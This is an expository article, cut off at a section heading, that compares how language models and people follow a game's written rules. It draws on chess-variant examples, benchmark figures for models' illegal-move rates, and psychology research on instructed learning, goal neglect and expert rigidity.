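# Learning a game from its written rules: language models and people compared

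## What does it take to play a game from its written rules?

Playing a game from its written rules means making legal moves with no preparation other than reading the rules. People do this when they learn a new board game from its leaflet. Artificial intelligence researchers use the same task as a test. In general game playing, a field that Michael Genesereth of Stanford University did much to shape, programs compete at games whose rules they receive only at the start, written in a formal language for describing games. Language models, the systems behind ChatGPT and its rivals, can take the rules in plain English instead.

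A common claim is that people and language models differ sharply in their ability to play a game from its written rules. According to this claim, a person who reads a short summary of the rules, or hears that one rule of a familiar game has changed, can immediately make legal moves, even if they are poor ones. A language model is said to make illegal moves even after repeating the same summary correctly.

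In Scientific American's *Truly Intelligent AI Could Play by the Rules, No Matter How Strange*, Vinay K. Chaudhri argued that most models fall short at following new rules because a prompt works on them more like a suggestion than a binding rule. Chaudhri proposed a "Gardner test", named after the puzzle writer Martin Gardner, in which a system learns the rules when the game begins and fails if it breaks one. In *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued more broadly that such systems lack a world model, a representation of how things change that is good enough to predict what a move will do. Marcus opens with an AI-generated video from June 2025 in which a chess player reaches across the board and slides the opponent's pawn sideways.

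NYU Tandon's *Why AI Still Can't Beat a New Video Game* summarises a paper by Julian Togelius and colleagues, who point out that the famous game-playing programs are each suited to a single game and can fail badly when its rules change slightly. AlphaZero, which plays chess, Go and shogi at a superhuman level, needs the rules before its training starts and isn't designed to read them as text. A language model can read written rules, so its failures need a different explanation.

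A language model is a program that predicts how a text continues. Training on a very large body of text sets its weights, the numbers that determine its predictions. That text includes a great deal about chess, so the weights come to encode much of it. Someone who wants the model to play a new game types the rules into the prompt, the text that the model reads before it answers. This doesn't change the weights, so the new rules are only in the prompt, and the model retains what it learned about the old ones. Researchers use the term "context learning" for the use of knowledge that appears only in the prompt. Reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, have room to go back to the rules and check a move against them.

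### The parts of a rule set

A rule set specifies five things: the starting position, the legal moves in each position, the effect of each move, the conditions that end the game, and the goal. In chess, the effects are easy to overlook because they seem obvious. A capture removes a piece, castling moves two pieces at once, and a pawn that reaches the far side becomes a different piece.

Legal moves and their effects depend on the state, meaning everything about a position that is needed to apply the rules. In chess, the state includes facts that a photograph of the board may not show: whose turn it is, whether the king or a rook has already moved (which rules out castling with that piece), and whether a pawn has just advanced two squares (which may allow a special capture).

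Changing one or more rules of a known game produces a variant. For example, a variant of chess might have the knight leap three squares one way and one to the side, instead of two and one. Enthusiasts of chess variants call this piece the camel, and it is centuries old, so it very likely appeared in a model's training data. The example still meets the standard in *Reasoning or Reciting?* (Wu, Qiu and colleagues, 2023), which required variants to differ from what a model would assume by default, but not to be new to it. The paper's chess variant, an early test of this kind, swapped the starting squares of knights and bishops.

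### One changed line

Chess players name a square by a letter for its file, a to h from White's left, and a number for its rank, counted from White's side. White's knights start on b1 and g1. Under the usual rule, the knight on b1 can open the game by moving to a3 or c3. The changed rule makes both moves illegal and lets it move to a4 or c4 instead. It can't move to e2 because White's own pawn is there.

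The changed rule has many consequences that are not written down. The altered knight moves three squares and one, which makes four, an even number, so it always lands on the colour it left, whereas the ordinary knight changes colour with every move. White's two knights start on opposite colours, so neither can ever protect the other. The altered knight is also less mobile. On an empty board, a leap of three and one in any given direction fits in 5 × 7 = 35 places, and there are eight directions, which gives 280 moves summed over all the squares. The ordinary knight has 6 × 7 × 8 = 336.

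The change also affects rules that don't mention knights. After 1.Nc4 (White's first move, knight to c4), White can usually continue 2.Nxb7, taking a pawn. This is check, because the black king on e8 is three files across and one rank up from b7. An ordinary knight needs at least three moves to attack e8. Black must respond to the check, so most moves that would otherwise be legal are not. Castling changes too, because a king may not cross a square that an enemy piece attacks. A black knight can travel from g8 to h5 to e4, where it attacks both d1 and f1, unlike an ordinary knight on e4, so White can't castle on either side.

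Much of the game stays the same, however, which makes it easy to test carelessly. White has twenty possible first moves in ordinary chess, sixteen by pawns and four by knights. White also has twenty in the altered game, with the same sixteen pawn moves but four different knight moves. A player who ignored the change and picked an ordinary first move at random would still make a legal move four times in five. A test can detect such a player through prior conflict, a case where habit from the usual game points to a different move than the stated rule does. A legality score averaged over every move in a game mostly counts positions without prior conflict.

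### Four abilities

"Knowing the rules" can mean being able to repeat a rule, list the legal moves, track the state of the game, or play well. Tests often don't separate these abilities, but a model can have one without the next.

A model asked how the knight moves can easily copy out "three squares and one" when the rule is in its prompt. To guard against confusion, Wu and colleagues asked a simple question about the changed condition (where do the knights and bishops start?) separately from the harder question of whether a given opening was legal. A fluently stated rule can also be wrong in ways that matter. In *Guessing Without Momentum* (2026), models played a puzzle game whose rules they had to infer, which is harder than reading them. In all four of the plays examined closely, the model named the new kind of tile at the start of the third level, once as a "color wheel". Yet in one third-level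 play, the model planned its route with a rule about the game's move bar that contradicted measurements it had printed itself.

Listing the legal moves requires applying the rule to a position. For the altered knight on b1, the answer is a4 and c4, not e2 or the usual a3 and c3. *ChessArena* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) tested this skill in ordinary chess by giving models a position and a square and asking for the piece on that square and all its legal moves. Some of the 200 questions were traps with no legal moves, for example because the square was empty or it was the other player's turn. OpenAI's GPT-4.1, which does not write out long reasoning before answering, identified the piece 98% of the time and found 92% of the legal moves, but about one in ten of the moves it listed was illegal. Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, also run without long reasoning, identified the piece four times in five and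 found only half the legal moves. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 scored 98.5% on every measure.

Tracking the state means keeping an accurate record of the position as moves accumulate. Suppose the altered game goes 1.Nc4 d5 2.Nxb7 Bxb7. Black pushes a pawn, White's knight takes on b7 with check, and the bishop from c8 recaptures. White is now a knight short, Black's bishop is on b7, c8 is empty, and it is White's turn. A model that loses track of any of these facts will make mistakes later, even if it applies the knight rule perfectly. *Can Large Language Models Develop Strategic Reasoning?* (2025) tested this skill on its own by giving models a position and one to five moves, then asking for the resulting position. All the models it tested did poorly.

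Świechowski, Żychowski and Mańdziuk (2026), in *Reasoning Capabilities of Large Language Models. Lessons Learned from General Game Playing*, found that listing the legal moves can be harder for a language model than working out the position after a single move. Given the rules of chess in a formal game language, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the next position exactly right in 85% of cases but produced a complete and correct list of legal moves in only 15%. On average, its lists overlapped with the true ones by 78%, but a chess position may allow dozens of moves, and a list that omits even one is incomplete.

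A legal move can still be a bad one. The check on b7 is legal, but it gives up a knight for a pawn. In Liu and colleagues' figures, the player that follows the rules more reliably does not always choose better moves. A program that picks at random from the legal moves never breaks the rules, and 15% of its choices are among the three best according to Stockfish, a very strong chess program. GPT-4.1, choosing without a list of legal moves, made a legal move 72% of the time, yet 29% of its choices were among the best three. ByteDance's reasoning model Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking listed a piece's legal moves almost perfectly but solved 11% of a set of chess puzzles, while o3 solved 56%.

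The legality of a model's moves is better evidence of whether it has learned the rules than their quality. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (2026) argues that strong human players rely on recognising familiar groups of pieces, so their moves may also get worse in strange positions, and a similar decline in a model proves little. The rules of legality are the same in every position, and applying them takes no strategic judgment, so someone who has mastered them should get slower in a strange position without making more illegal moves. This argument is convincing for ordinary chess. It is weaker for the altered knight, because a practised player also has to suppress a habit, and people may make illegal moves too.

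### The conditions of a test

A harness is the software that shows a model the game, passes on its moves and manages its memory. Its settings can matter as much as the choice of model. In *LLM Chess* (Kolasani, Saplin and colleagues, 2025), models played ordinary chess against an opponent that moved at random, with thirty games per setting and a draw counted as half a win. In the standard set-up, a model had to request the board, request the legal moves and submit its move as separate actions. OpenAI's o4-mini, on its low reasoning setting, scored 73%. When the harness put the board and the legal moves in the prompt, so that the model only had to submit a move, it scored 97%. Part of what looks like failure to follow a game's rules can therefore be trouble with the format of the conversation, which this benchmark also counts as a loss.

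The most important factor is whether the harness supplies the legal moves. If it does, the list for the altered game already contains a4 and c4, so a model that never read the knight rule will still play legally if it chooses from the list. Liu and colleagues measured how often models chose a legal move in ordinary chess with and without such a list. They also measured this without showing the board, so the model had to work out the position from the moves so far.

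| Model (all from 2025) | Board and list of legal moves | Board only | Past moves only |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 99.6% | 98.0% | 86.9% |
| Doubao-Seed-1.6-Thinking | 99.8% | 90.7% | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99.4% | 85.5% | 68.7% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 100.0% | 82.5% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | 97.5% | 71.6% | 72.7% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99.6% | 68.4% | 77.3% |

The six models are nearly indistinguishable with the list but spread over thirty points without it. However, a list does not help every model in every harness. When Kolasani and colleagues removed the option to ask for one, the score of xAI's Grok 3 Mini fell from 62% to 37%, while o4-mini's rose from 73% to 87%.

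Hiding the board tests whether a model can keep track of the position as well as whether it can play legal moves. Liu and colleagues read the answers and found that DeepSeek-R1 and the Doubao model tried to rebuild the position but had great difficulty, especially in long games. GPT-4.1 mostly continued from the last move, more or less guessing, which may be why it did no worse without the board. An illegal knight move under these conditions is weak evidence that a model doesn't know how knights move, since it may have the knight on the wrong square. The format in which the board is shown can also affect results. o4-mini's score rose from 73% to 95% when Kolasani and colleagues replaced a diagram made of chess symbols with the standard one-line text code for positions. The same change raised Grok 3 Mini's score by a negligible half a point in thirty games.

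Allowing retries after an illegal move can greatly reduce a model's chance of forfeiting a game. Suppose a model makes a legal move 98 times in 100 and its errors are independent. If a single illegal move forfeits the game, the model will forfeit about 55% of forty-move games (1 − 0.98⁴⁰). With three retries, it forfeits only after four illegal attempts in a row, which happens about once in six million moves (0.02⁴). Real errors are probably not independent, because a model that has misread a position may misread it again. The August 2025 AI chess tournament on Kaggle, Google's data science platform, allowed three retries before a forfeit and supplied no list of moves, according to SiliconANGLE's *Google’s Kaggle to host AI chess tournament* (2025). *AutoHarness* (Lou, Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues, 2026) attributes 78% of Gemini 2.5 Flash's losses in Kaggle's chess competition to illegal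 moves.

A retry also gives the model information. A model that tries 1.Nc3 in the altered game and is told the move is illegal learns that its habit is wrong, or it can push a pawn without showing that it understands the altered rules. *Generalization or Memorization?* (2026) reports substantial gains, in both legality and accuracy on chess puzzles, from adding a program that checks the model's moves. The model and the checker achieve those gains together, so a fair report of a test with retries would give the share of first attempts that were legal.

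The last condition is whether the model may run code. The Kaggle tournament barred outside tools. Lou and colleagues instead had Gemini 2.5 Flash write its own harness, a program to keep it from making illegal moves. For the altered knight, such a program needs only a few changed numbers, and once they are right, it will still apply the rule correctly on move thirty. The test then measures whether the model can translate a rule into code correctly once, which is easier in one respect than applying the rule at every turn. This is closer to the situation of a person who keeps the leaflet open beside the board.

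## How well do people learn new rules, and what happens when a familiar rule changes?

To compare a language model with a person who has just read a game's rules, we need to know how well the person does. The common assumption is that people make legal moves straight away and follow the new rule when one changes. Psychologists have studied most parts of this ability, usually with simpler tasks than board games, and their results partly support the assumption. People are very good at acting on a short instruction they have never followed before. They do worse when the instructions get longer or go against a habit, and they sometimes break a rule they can still state correctly.

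### Acting on instructions at the first attempt

In *Rapid instructed task learning*, Cole, Laurent and Stocco (2012) proposed the title phrase as a term for learning a new task quickly from instructions, typically on the first trial. In one of their examples, someone playing checkers for the first time without instructions would have to try dozens of possible actions and aims until a teacher rewarded a valid move and, eventually, a win. In another, which uses a grid of 16 possible tasks, a learner may need 16 attempts to find the right task by trial and error, but only one after reading "Point left when you see a hollow diamond".

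This ability is hard to measure because after one attempt at a task, people can draw on their memory of it. Researchers therefore give each participant many new tasks and pool the first attempts. In a 2010 experiment, Michael Cole and colleagues combined twelve simple rules into 64 tasks. Each task consisted of a question about two words, a rule for comparing the two answers, and a finger to respond with. In one task, for example, participants had to press a button with the left index finger if the answer to "is it sweet?" was the same for both words, and with the left middle finger otherwise. For "grape" and "apple", the correct response was the index finger because both are sweet.

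People responded correctly about 90% of the time on the first trial. Cole and colleagues give the same figure for another 2010 experiment, in which Hannes Ruge and Uta Wolfensteller had people learn which response went with each of several unfamiliar shapes. Macaque monkeys took 20 trials to reach 90% on a comparable task, after months of training on the general procedure, which people learned in minutes at most. Kanzi, a bonobo who understood dozens of English words, came closer to people, carrying out new spoken requests such as "Knife the sweet potatoes" with 74% accuracy.

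Cole and colleagues attribute the human result to compositionality, the reuse of familiar parts in new combinations. A hundred concepts make 4,950 pairs and 161,700 triplets, so someone who can combine known concepts freely can understand a huge number of new tasks. For a chess player, "three squares one way and one to the side" is a new rule made of familiar parts. *Rapid instructed task learning (but not automatic effects of instructions)* notes, however, that people show this ability mostly in relatively simple tasks that combine a few familiar elements. Learning a single changed rule in chess fits that description, unlike learning a long rulebook.

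A 90% success rate is impressive on a task that nobody has done before, but it would be poor in a board game. If players broke a rule on one move in ten, and the errors were independent, only about a third of them would make ten legal moves in a row at the start of a game (0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35). The figure does not apply directly to games, because in Cole's experiment one wrong answer out of three judgments (is this sweet, is that sweet, are they the same?) made the whole trial count as an error, and people had only seconds to respond. *It's Hard to Prepare for Task Novelty* describes these three-part tasks as "rather challenging for participants to perform well" and uses a simplified version. Cole and colleagues also report that behaviour changes sharply between the first and second encounters with a task, so a first-trial error rate may not last beyond the first few moves of a game.

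### Judging and playing unfamiliar games

*People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (Collins, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses 121 two-player board games based on tic-tac-toe, almost all of them new to the participants. Players place pieces on a grid, and in most of the games the first to make a line of a given length wins. The games differ in the size and shape of the board, the length of the line, and the directions that count. In some games, one player opens with two pieces or needs a shorter line than the other. In the misère games, whoever completes a line loses.

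More than 1,000 people took part, in separate groups. One group of 238 read a description of each game, looked at a blank board, and estimated how likely the game was to end in a draw and how likely the first player was to win if it didn't. They had to think about each game for at least a minute and could try out moves on a practice board. Another 246 people rated how much fun the games would be. A group of 302 played each other, one round each of five new games and tic-tac-toe. Another 314 watched recordings of those matches and predicted the next move.

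The two estimates from the first group give an expected payoff for the first player, counting a win as 1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0. For example, expecting a draw in 20% of games and a first-player win in 75% of the rest implies a payoff of 0.8 × (0.75 − 0.25) = 0.4. For the 78 games where the researchers could calculate the payoff under perfect play, people's average estimates tracked it fairly well, accounting for 62% of its variation (R² = 0.62). So people can work out a good deal about a game from its written rules before playing it.

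To explain how, Collins and colleagues built a computer model called the Intuitive Gamer. It imagines a handful of quick games between two sensible beginners who never look more than one move ahead. Each imagined beginner scores every available move by adding three terms, which an earlier version of the work, Zhang, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *People use fast, goal-directed simulation to reason about novel games*, weights equally:

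value of a move = 2ᵃ + 2ᵇ + 2ᶜ

Here the exponent *a* is the length of the longest line that the move creates, provided the line can still grow into a winning one. *b* is the length of the line that the move stops the opponent from making, minus a half because people tend to care more about attack than defence. *c* rises to 1 at the centre of the board. A winning move adds 1 to *a*, and the half is not subtracted from *b* if the move stops an immediate loss. If four in a row wins, completing a line contributes 2⁵ = 32, blocking the opponent's fourth piece 2⁴ = 16, making three in a row 2³ = 8, and stopping the opponent from making three about 5.7. The imagined player then chooses at random but strongly favours higher-scoring moves.

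When the model simulated six games per judgment, its payoffs matched people's with an R² of 0.81. One half of the participants predicted the other half with an R² of 0.82, so the model explained almost all the variation it could. A model that looked about five moves ahead did worse (0.65), as did one that moved at random (0.47). People's use of the practice board also suggests that they imagine only a few games. Zhang and colleagues saw many participants playing against imaginary opponents, often badly, but almost nobody cleared the board and started again more than five times.

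The Intuitive Gamer also predicted people's choices across 9,892 moves better than the expert and random models did. It was the best of the three in 37 of the 41 games, counting tic-tac-toe, though a deeper model did about as well late in a game, when there were fewer moves to consider. Players had to spend only five seconds on a game's description before they could start. Because the model scores moves according to which lines win, its success in predicting their moves shows that they understood the goal. This is good evidence that people can turn a short written rule into purposeful play immediately.

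These games provide much weaker evidence about how well people learn which moves are legal. In every one of them, a player puts a piece on an empty square, as in tic-tac-toe. Apart from the occasional double opening move, the new rules concern how to win, so a player who misunderstood them would usually play badly rather than illegally. A test of the altered knight requires a player to work out from a written rule where a piece may go, which these games hardly ever require.

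In pilot runs, some participants were confused about which directions a winning line could run, so the researchers added the sentence "Horizontal, vertical, and diagonal all count" to the descriptions. The confusion may have arisen because the original descriptions didn't specify the directions, but it occurred in a game whose rules fit into one line. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed people understood what they read, and call this understanding "a nontrivial cognitive process in its own right".

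The Intuitive Gamer model fits people less well in misère games, where completing a line, the goal in tic-tac-toe, loses the game. Players' experience of tic-tac-toe could conflict with the new rule here, but the weaker fit doesn't show that they fell back on the old goal. They may have followed the new rule and thought about it in a way the model doesn't capture. People didn't mind the reversal, since the game they rated most fun was a misère game on a 5 × 5 board. *Evaluating Language Models' Evaluations of Games* (2025) later presented the same 121 games to language models.

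### Knowing a rule and not following it

People can repeat a rule and then break it, as language models are said to do, and psychologists have studied this for decades. Baumann and Ruge (2025), in *Implementation and recognition of novel negatively instructed stimulus-response rules*, explain that in many theories, a person receives an instruction as a statement and must then convert it into a form that can guide action. Brain damage can separate knowing a rule from following it. Cole and colleagues recount studies from the 1960s and 1970s in which patients with damage to the lateral prefrontal cortex, a region towards the front of the brain, seemed to understand and remember instructions but could not carry them out. By contrast, the patient known as H.M. could not store new rules in long-term memory but could follow the rules of a task that involved tracing a figure in a mirror.

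Healthy people show a milder version of the same failure, called goal neglect. Duncan, Schramm and colleagues (2012), in *Task rules, working memory, and fluid intelligence*, tested 88 adults aged 19 to 65 whose intelligence test scores covered roughly the normal range. Each person did two tasks, one with pictures of animals and one with coloured shapes, and each task had five rules for deciding which key to press. Participants studied each rule for thirty seconds, with an example. The experimenters then asked them how they would respond in each situation, corrected any mistakes, and asked again until all the answers were right. The participants then did 16 practice trials.

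Even so, people got only 56% of the scored trials right on average. In 28% of cases, someone neglected a rule, which the researchers defined as following it on fewer than a quarter of the trials that called for it. In 65% of these cases, the person could still describe the rule correctly at the end. So in about 18% of all cases, someone knew a rule before and after the task but hardly ever followed it in between. The participants had to pass a strict test on the rules before they played, which few people who read a game's leaflet have to do.

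These tasks were much faster than a board game, with a new display every 2.3 seconds, and the participants couldn't look back at the instructions. The results therefore don't show that beginners at a board game break nearly half the rules. But speed can't be the whole explanation for the neglect, because an experiment that Duncan and colleagues published in 2008 produced more of it without changing the trials.

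In *Goal neglect and knowledge chunking in the construction of novel behaviour* (Bhandari and Duncan, 2014), participants saw two digits, each inside a coloured shape. If the shapes matched in colour or in form but not in both, participants had to press a key on the side of the larger digit. If the shapes matched in both respects or in neither, they had to do nothing. One group also learned and practised an extra rule, to add the digits and say the sum if they appeared without shapes. The experimenters then told this group that no such digits would appear, and none did. Both groups therefore did the same task, but the group that had learned the extra rule was much more likely to neglect one of the others. A common mistake was to press a key when the shapes matched in both respects. As in the later study, people often remembered the rule they were breaking.

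In *Fluid Intelligence Predicts Novel Rule Implementation in a Distributed Frontoparietal Control Network*, participants similarly missed more targets when they had four rules to remember than when they had two, even though only one rule applied at any moment.

Bhandari and Duncan's experiments show that neglect depends on how many rules belong to the same part of a task, rather than on the total number. When people did tasks made of two separate parts, adding rules to one part increased neglect in that part and had no effect on the other. Neglect began in the first few trials, as people started to use what they had read, and then persisted. If this carries over to games, a long leaflet that covers setting up, moving and scoring under separate headings may be easier to follow than its length suggests. Castling could be harder than it looks, because several conditions apply to the same move.

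It is less clear why people make errors when they know the rule. *Neural representation of newly instructed rule identities during early implementation trials* tested the hypothesis that harder instructions cause errors by leaving a weaker trace of the rule in the brain, but brain scans did not support it. The paper suggests instead that people may retrieve the rule correctly and then fail to carry it out, although finding no difference in brain activity is only indirect evidence for that.

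People also vary a great deal. In the 2012 study by Duncan and colleagues, success at following the rules correlated at 0.57 with fluid intelligence, the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. The correlation was the same after the researchers excluded every rule that a participant could not describe at the end, so differences in forgetting did not explain it. A comparison between models and people therefore needs to specify which people are being compared.

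### When the old habit is wrong

A player given the altered knight has to apply a new rule and stop applying an old one. Young children find this difficult even in very simple games. In a 1996 experiment, Philip Zelazo and colleagues asked children to sort cards by one feature and then switch to another. Many of the children knew the new rule but kept sorting by the old one, much as critics say language models do. Bhandari and Duncan, who cite the experiment as a form of goal neglect, add that children do better when something helps them keep the two rules separate, such as printing the two features in different places on the card.

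In 1989, the psychologists Peter Frensch and Robert Sternberg had bridge experts and novices play modified versions of the game against a computer. Some modifications changed what the players saw, and others changed the deeper structure of the game. In chess, unfamiliar piece shapes would be a change of appearance, while the altered knight would be a change of structure. *Inflexibility of experts* (Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet, 2008) reports that the experts had more trouble than the novices in adapting to structural changes, whereas the novices had more trouble with changes of appearance. The usual explanation is that years of practice had made the experts' procedures automatic and therefore hard to replace.

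The experts still played the modified game better than the novices did. Their performance dropped more, but it started from a higher level. The result is about how well people played, so it doesn't show how often they tried to break the new rules.

Bilalić and colleagues object that changing the rules of bridge creates a new game, in which bridge experts are not experts. This is fair if the question is whether expertise makes people rigid in their own field, but it matters less here, where the question is how people cope with a new game made from an old one. Their more relevant point is that when people carry over a habit that no longer works, their performance suffers, so they usually notice the problem and can correct it. Someone who moves the altered knight in the old way may do it only once if another player objects.

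Bilalić and colleagues studied habit in ordinary chess, without changing the rules. They looked for the Einstellung effect, in which a familiar solution stops people from finding a better one. In the classic demonstration, from 1942, Abraham Luchins gave people puzzles about measuring water with jugs. Those who had solved several puzzles by one method tended to keep using it, and 64% of them then failed on a puzzle that only a simpler method could solve, compared with 5% of a group without this experience.

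The chess players looked for the shortest way to win from a position with two solutions. One was the "smothered mate", a famous five-move pattern in which the player sacrifices the queen so that an enemy piece blocks the king's escape. The other was a less familiar checkmate in three moves. Players who missed the shorter mate then saw the same position with one bishop moved, which ruled out the smothered mate but not the shorter one. Weaker players saw only this second position.

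| Level of player | Found the shorter mate when both were possible | Found it when the familiar mate was impossible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmaster | 6 of 6 | not tested |
| International master | 3 of 6 | all |
| Master | 2 of 11 | all |
| Candidate master | 0 of 11 | all |
| Class A (strong club player) | not tested | 5 of 8 |
| Class B | not tested | 1 of 8 |
| Class C (average rated player) | not tested | 0 of 8 |

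Candidate masters did no better when the familiar mate was available than average players did when it wasn't. Similarly, masters who had the familiar mate available performed about as well as class B players who didn't. Bilalić and colleagues conclude that the familiar solution lowered most of the experts' performance by about three standard deviations of playing strength, or 600 rating points, a gap that leaves the weaker player practically no chance. The groups are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain. The strongest players were not affected, which counts against the idea that more expertise always makes people more rigid.

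All the players noticed the familiar smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed gave up after a median of eight or nine seconds. When the smothered mate was impossible, the same kinds of player took much longer to find the short one: 23 seconds on average for international masters, 44 for masters and 120 for candidate masters. They had also already spent some time on a nearly identical position. Some of the failures may therefore have come from stopping early, as people do when they have a good answer, and not from an inability to see past the habit. Bilalić and colleagues reply that the players who found the shorter mate searched for no longer than those who missed it. That shows why the stronger players did better, but a candidate master who normally needs two minutes was unlikely to find the mate in eight seconds.

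Chess players underestimate the effect. Twelve experts who had seen both solutions predicted that 59% of candidate masters and 74% of masters would find the shorter one, but none of the candidate masters and only 18% of the masters did.

A master who settles for the smothered mate has still played legal moves and won the game. The experiment shows that habit can keep people from seeing a better move even when they are looking for one, but it doesn't show that habit makes them break rules. Players are also more likely to find out that they have broken a rule, because an opponent will usually object to an illegal move, while a player who wins by checkmate may never learn that a shorter one existed.

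### How often do beginners make illegal moves?

None of these experiments measured how often people misread rulebooks, or how often people who have just read a game's rules attempt an illegal move. The games in Collins and colleagues' study made illegal moves almost impossible, Duncan and colleagues studied key presses under time pressure, and Bilalić and colleagues tested experienced players who had known the rules for years. The common claim that people play legally as soon as they have read the rules is therefore an extrapolation from these findings and from everyday experience.

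Everyday experience probably makes people look better at learning rules than they are. When a beginner moves a bishop like a rook, the opponent points it out, the beginner takes the move back, and both soon forget it. Chess websites block illegal moves. A physical board shows the current position, and players can check the rules leaflet at any time. A test harness gives a model the same kinds of help when it shows the board and allows retries. Human beginners hardly ever face the conditions of a model that sees only a list of past moves and forfeits on its first illegal move.

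Judging by the instruction experiments, most people's first moves would probably be legal if the rule were short, the board were visible and there were no time limit. But the experiments give no reason to expect people to avoid illegal moves entirely, especially where the old and new rules conflict. Studies of models can easily make the standard of comparison a player that never breaks the rules. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, for example, compares the models' play with that of a program that picks randomly from the legal moves and that of Leela Chess Zero, a very strong chess program. Neither program makes illegal moves, so the comparison cannot show whether a human beginner would make fewer illegal moves than a language model in the same positions.

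## Do models keep to the rules of ordinary chess in unfamiliar positions?

A model that makes illegal moves in ordinary chess will also make them in altered chess, for reasons unrelated to the alteration. Before attributing an illegal move to a changed rule, researchers need to know how often the model breaks the ordinary rules. They should measure that rate in positions about as unfamiliar as those the altered game produces, because a model that has read many chess games may play a standard opening legally from memory.

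Small error rates add up over a game. If errors are independent and each move is legal with probability *p*, the chance of playing *n* legal moves in a row is *pⁿ*. A model that plays a legal move in 99% of single positions would therefore complete a forty-move game without an illegal move about 67% of the time (0.99⁴⁰), breaking a rule in about one game in three. At 99.9%, it would complete about 96% of games without an illegal move. To break a rule in at most one game in twenty, it would have to make no more than about one illegal move in 780.

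### Legality over whole games

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) reports on chess games that Kaggle ran between eleven leading models of February 2026, as a successor to its August 2025 tournament. Each pair played forty games. On every turn, the model received the current position and all the moves so far. As in 2025, it had three retries per turn and no list of legal moves, and after an illegal or badly formatted move it was told only that the move was invalid. The best-performing of Google's Gemini models needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 consistently needed more than five and often more than ten.

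When a weaker model needed many retries, only 10–20% of them typically came in the first half of the game. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suspect that memorised openings are part of the reason. *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* gives an idea of how long memory could help. It generated 50 games from Stockfish's top three moves in each position and looked up every position in a database of more than 2.7 million games by strong players. The share of positions found in the database fell quickly and was lowest around move thirty. An ordinary game therefore tests a model on familiar positions first and unfamiliar ones later, and an average over the whole game mixes the two.

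More recent figures come from a small independent leaderboard, ChessBenchLLM's *LLMs ranked by Lichess Classical rating*, which covered about 140 models and settings by November 2026. Its harness shows the model the position in two formats, the past moves and the model's earlier reasoning. ChessBenchLLM allows one retry after an illegal move, and a second illegal move forfeits the game. The table gives the share of first attempts that were legal and the chance this implies of making forty legal moves in a row, if errors are independent.

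| Model and setting | Released | Games | Legal first attempts | Chance of forty in a row |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 204 | 86.9% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5, no thinking | August 2025 | 54 | 91.2% | 3% |
| GPT-5, medium | August 2025 | 22 | 100.0% | 98% or more |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, medium | February 2026 | 60 | 99.5% | 82% |
| GPT-5.5, no thinking | April 2026 | 20 | 93.1% | 6% |
| GPT-5.5, medium | April 2026 | 41 | 97.6% | 38% |
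| GPT-6 Astra, high | September 2026 | 61 | 99.5% | 82% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, high | November 2026 | 11 | 98.2% | 48% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon, medium | November 2026 | 13 | 99.8% | 92% |

Many of these samples are small, and the figure for Claude Fable 5.2 could easily be off by a percentage point. The effect of reasoning before a move is clearer than the differences between companies. GPT-5.5 made about three times as many illegal attempts without thinking as with a medium amount. But more thinking does not always help, since the same model made slightly more illegal attempts on its highest thinking setting (3.2%) than on its lowest (2.0%).

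A high score in ordinary games is weak evidence that a model has mastered the rules. GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct, from September 2023, does no separate reasoning, yet 99.6% of its first attempts were legal over 118 games, and it has the highest rating of any non-reasoning model on the list. The figure for the closely related GPT-3.5 Turbo was 47.8%. A likely explanation is that the first model is better at continuing the kind of game record found in its training data. If so, its score in ordinary games reveals little about what it would do in a position that no such game contains.

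Illegal moves limit how high a model's rating can be. ChessBenchLLM assigns a rating of 400 to a player that picks random legal moves, and GPT-4's rating is 6, probably because it forfeits so often. The top model, Gemini 4 Carbon, has a rating of 2243 on the scale of the chess site Lichess. The leaderboard converts this to about 2130 on the international chess federation's scale, which is the level of a strong club player. The uncertainty is about 200 points either way. According to ChessBenchLLM, models would probably do worse against people, who are better at finding and exploiting an opponent's recurring weaknesses.

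These ratings are much higher than those of a year earlier, but ratings from different tests are not on the same scale. Kolasani and colleagues tested OpenAI's o3, on its low reasoning setting, against a chess engine of adjustable strength and estimated its rating at 758, slightly above the average player on chess.com. o3's rating is 1009 in Game Arena, where the weakest model in the tournament is set at zero, and 1334 in ChessBenchLLM. Models were also only modestly strong on new problems. Epoch AI (2025), a research organisation, generated chess puzzles with a single best move each, and as of 10 December 2025 no leading model had solved as many as 40% of them.

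When Kolasani and colleagues tested models against a random opponent, playing strength hardly mattered for most of them. The 29 non-reasoning models that scored any points lost 72% of their games by failing to produce a valid action in the allowed attempts. They won 0.7% and lost 2.8% by checkmate. The 15 reasoning models won 45% of their games, lost 24% through invalid actions, and were never checkmated. Since models could ask for the legal moves, most of these invalid actions probably came from trouble following the procedure.

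Some critics take illegal moves as proof that models lose track of the board. *ChessBench* (2026), a summary that Anthropic's Claude wrote of a different leaderboard with a similar name, makes this case. Its main evidence is that a Claude Opus model's share of legal moves rose from 8% to 73% when it received a list of them. But the list would help just as much if the model tracked every piece correctly and applied the rules badly, as the summary acknowledges. Neither explanation accounts for the 27% of moves that were illegal even with the list. The summary's figures are also second-hand and conflict with other evidence. It rates Gemini 3.1 Pro at 1149, a beginner's level, while ChessBenchLLM rates it above 2000. In Game Arena and ChessBenchLLM, the harness gives the model the current position before every move, so an illegal move there must come from misreading the position or misapplying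 a rule, not from forgetting earlier moves.

### Positions that no real game would reach

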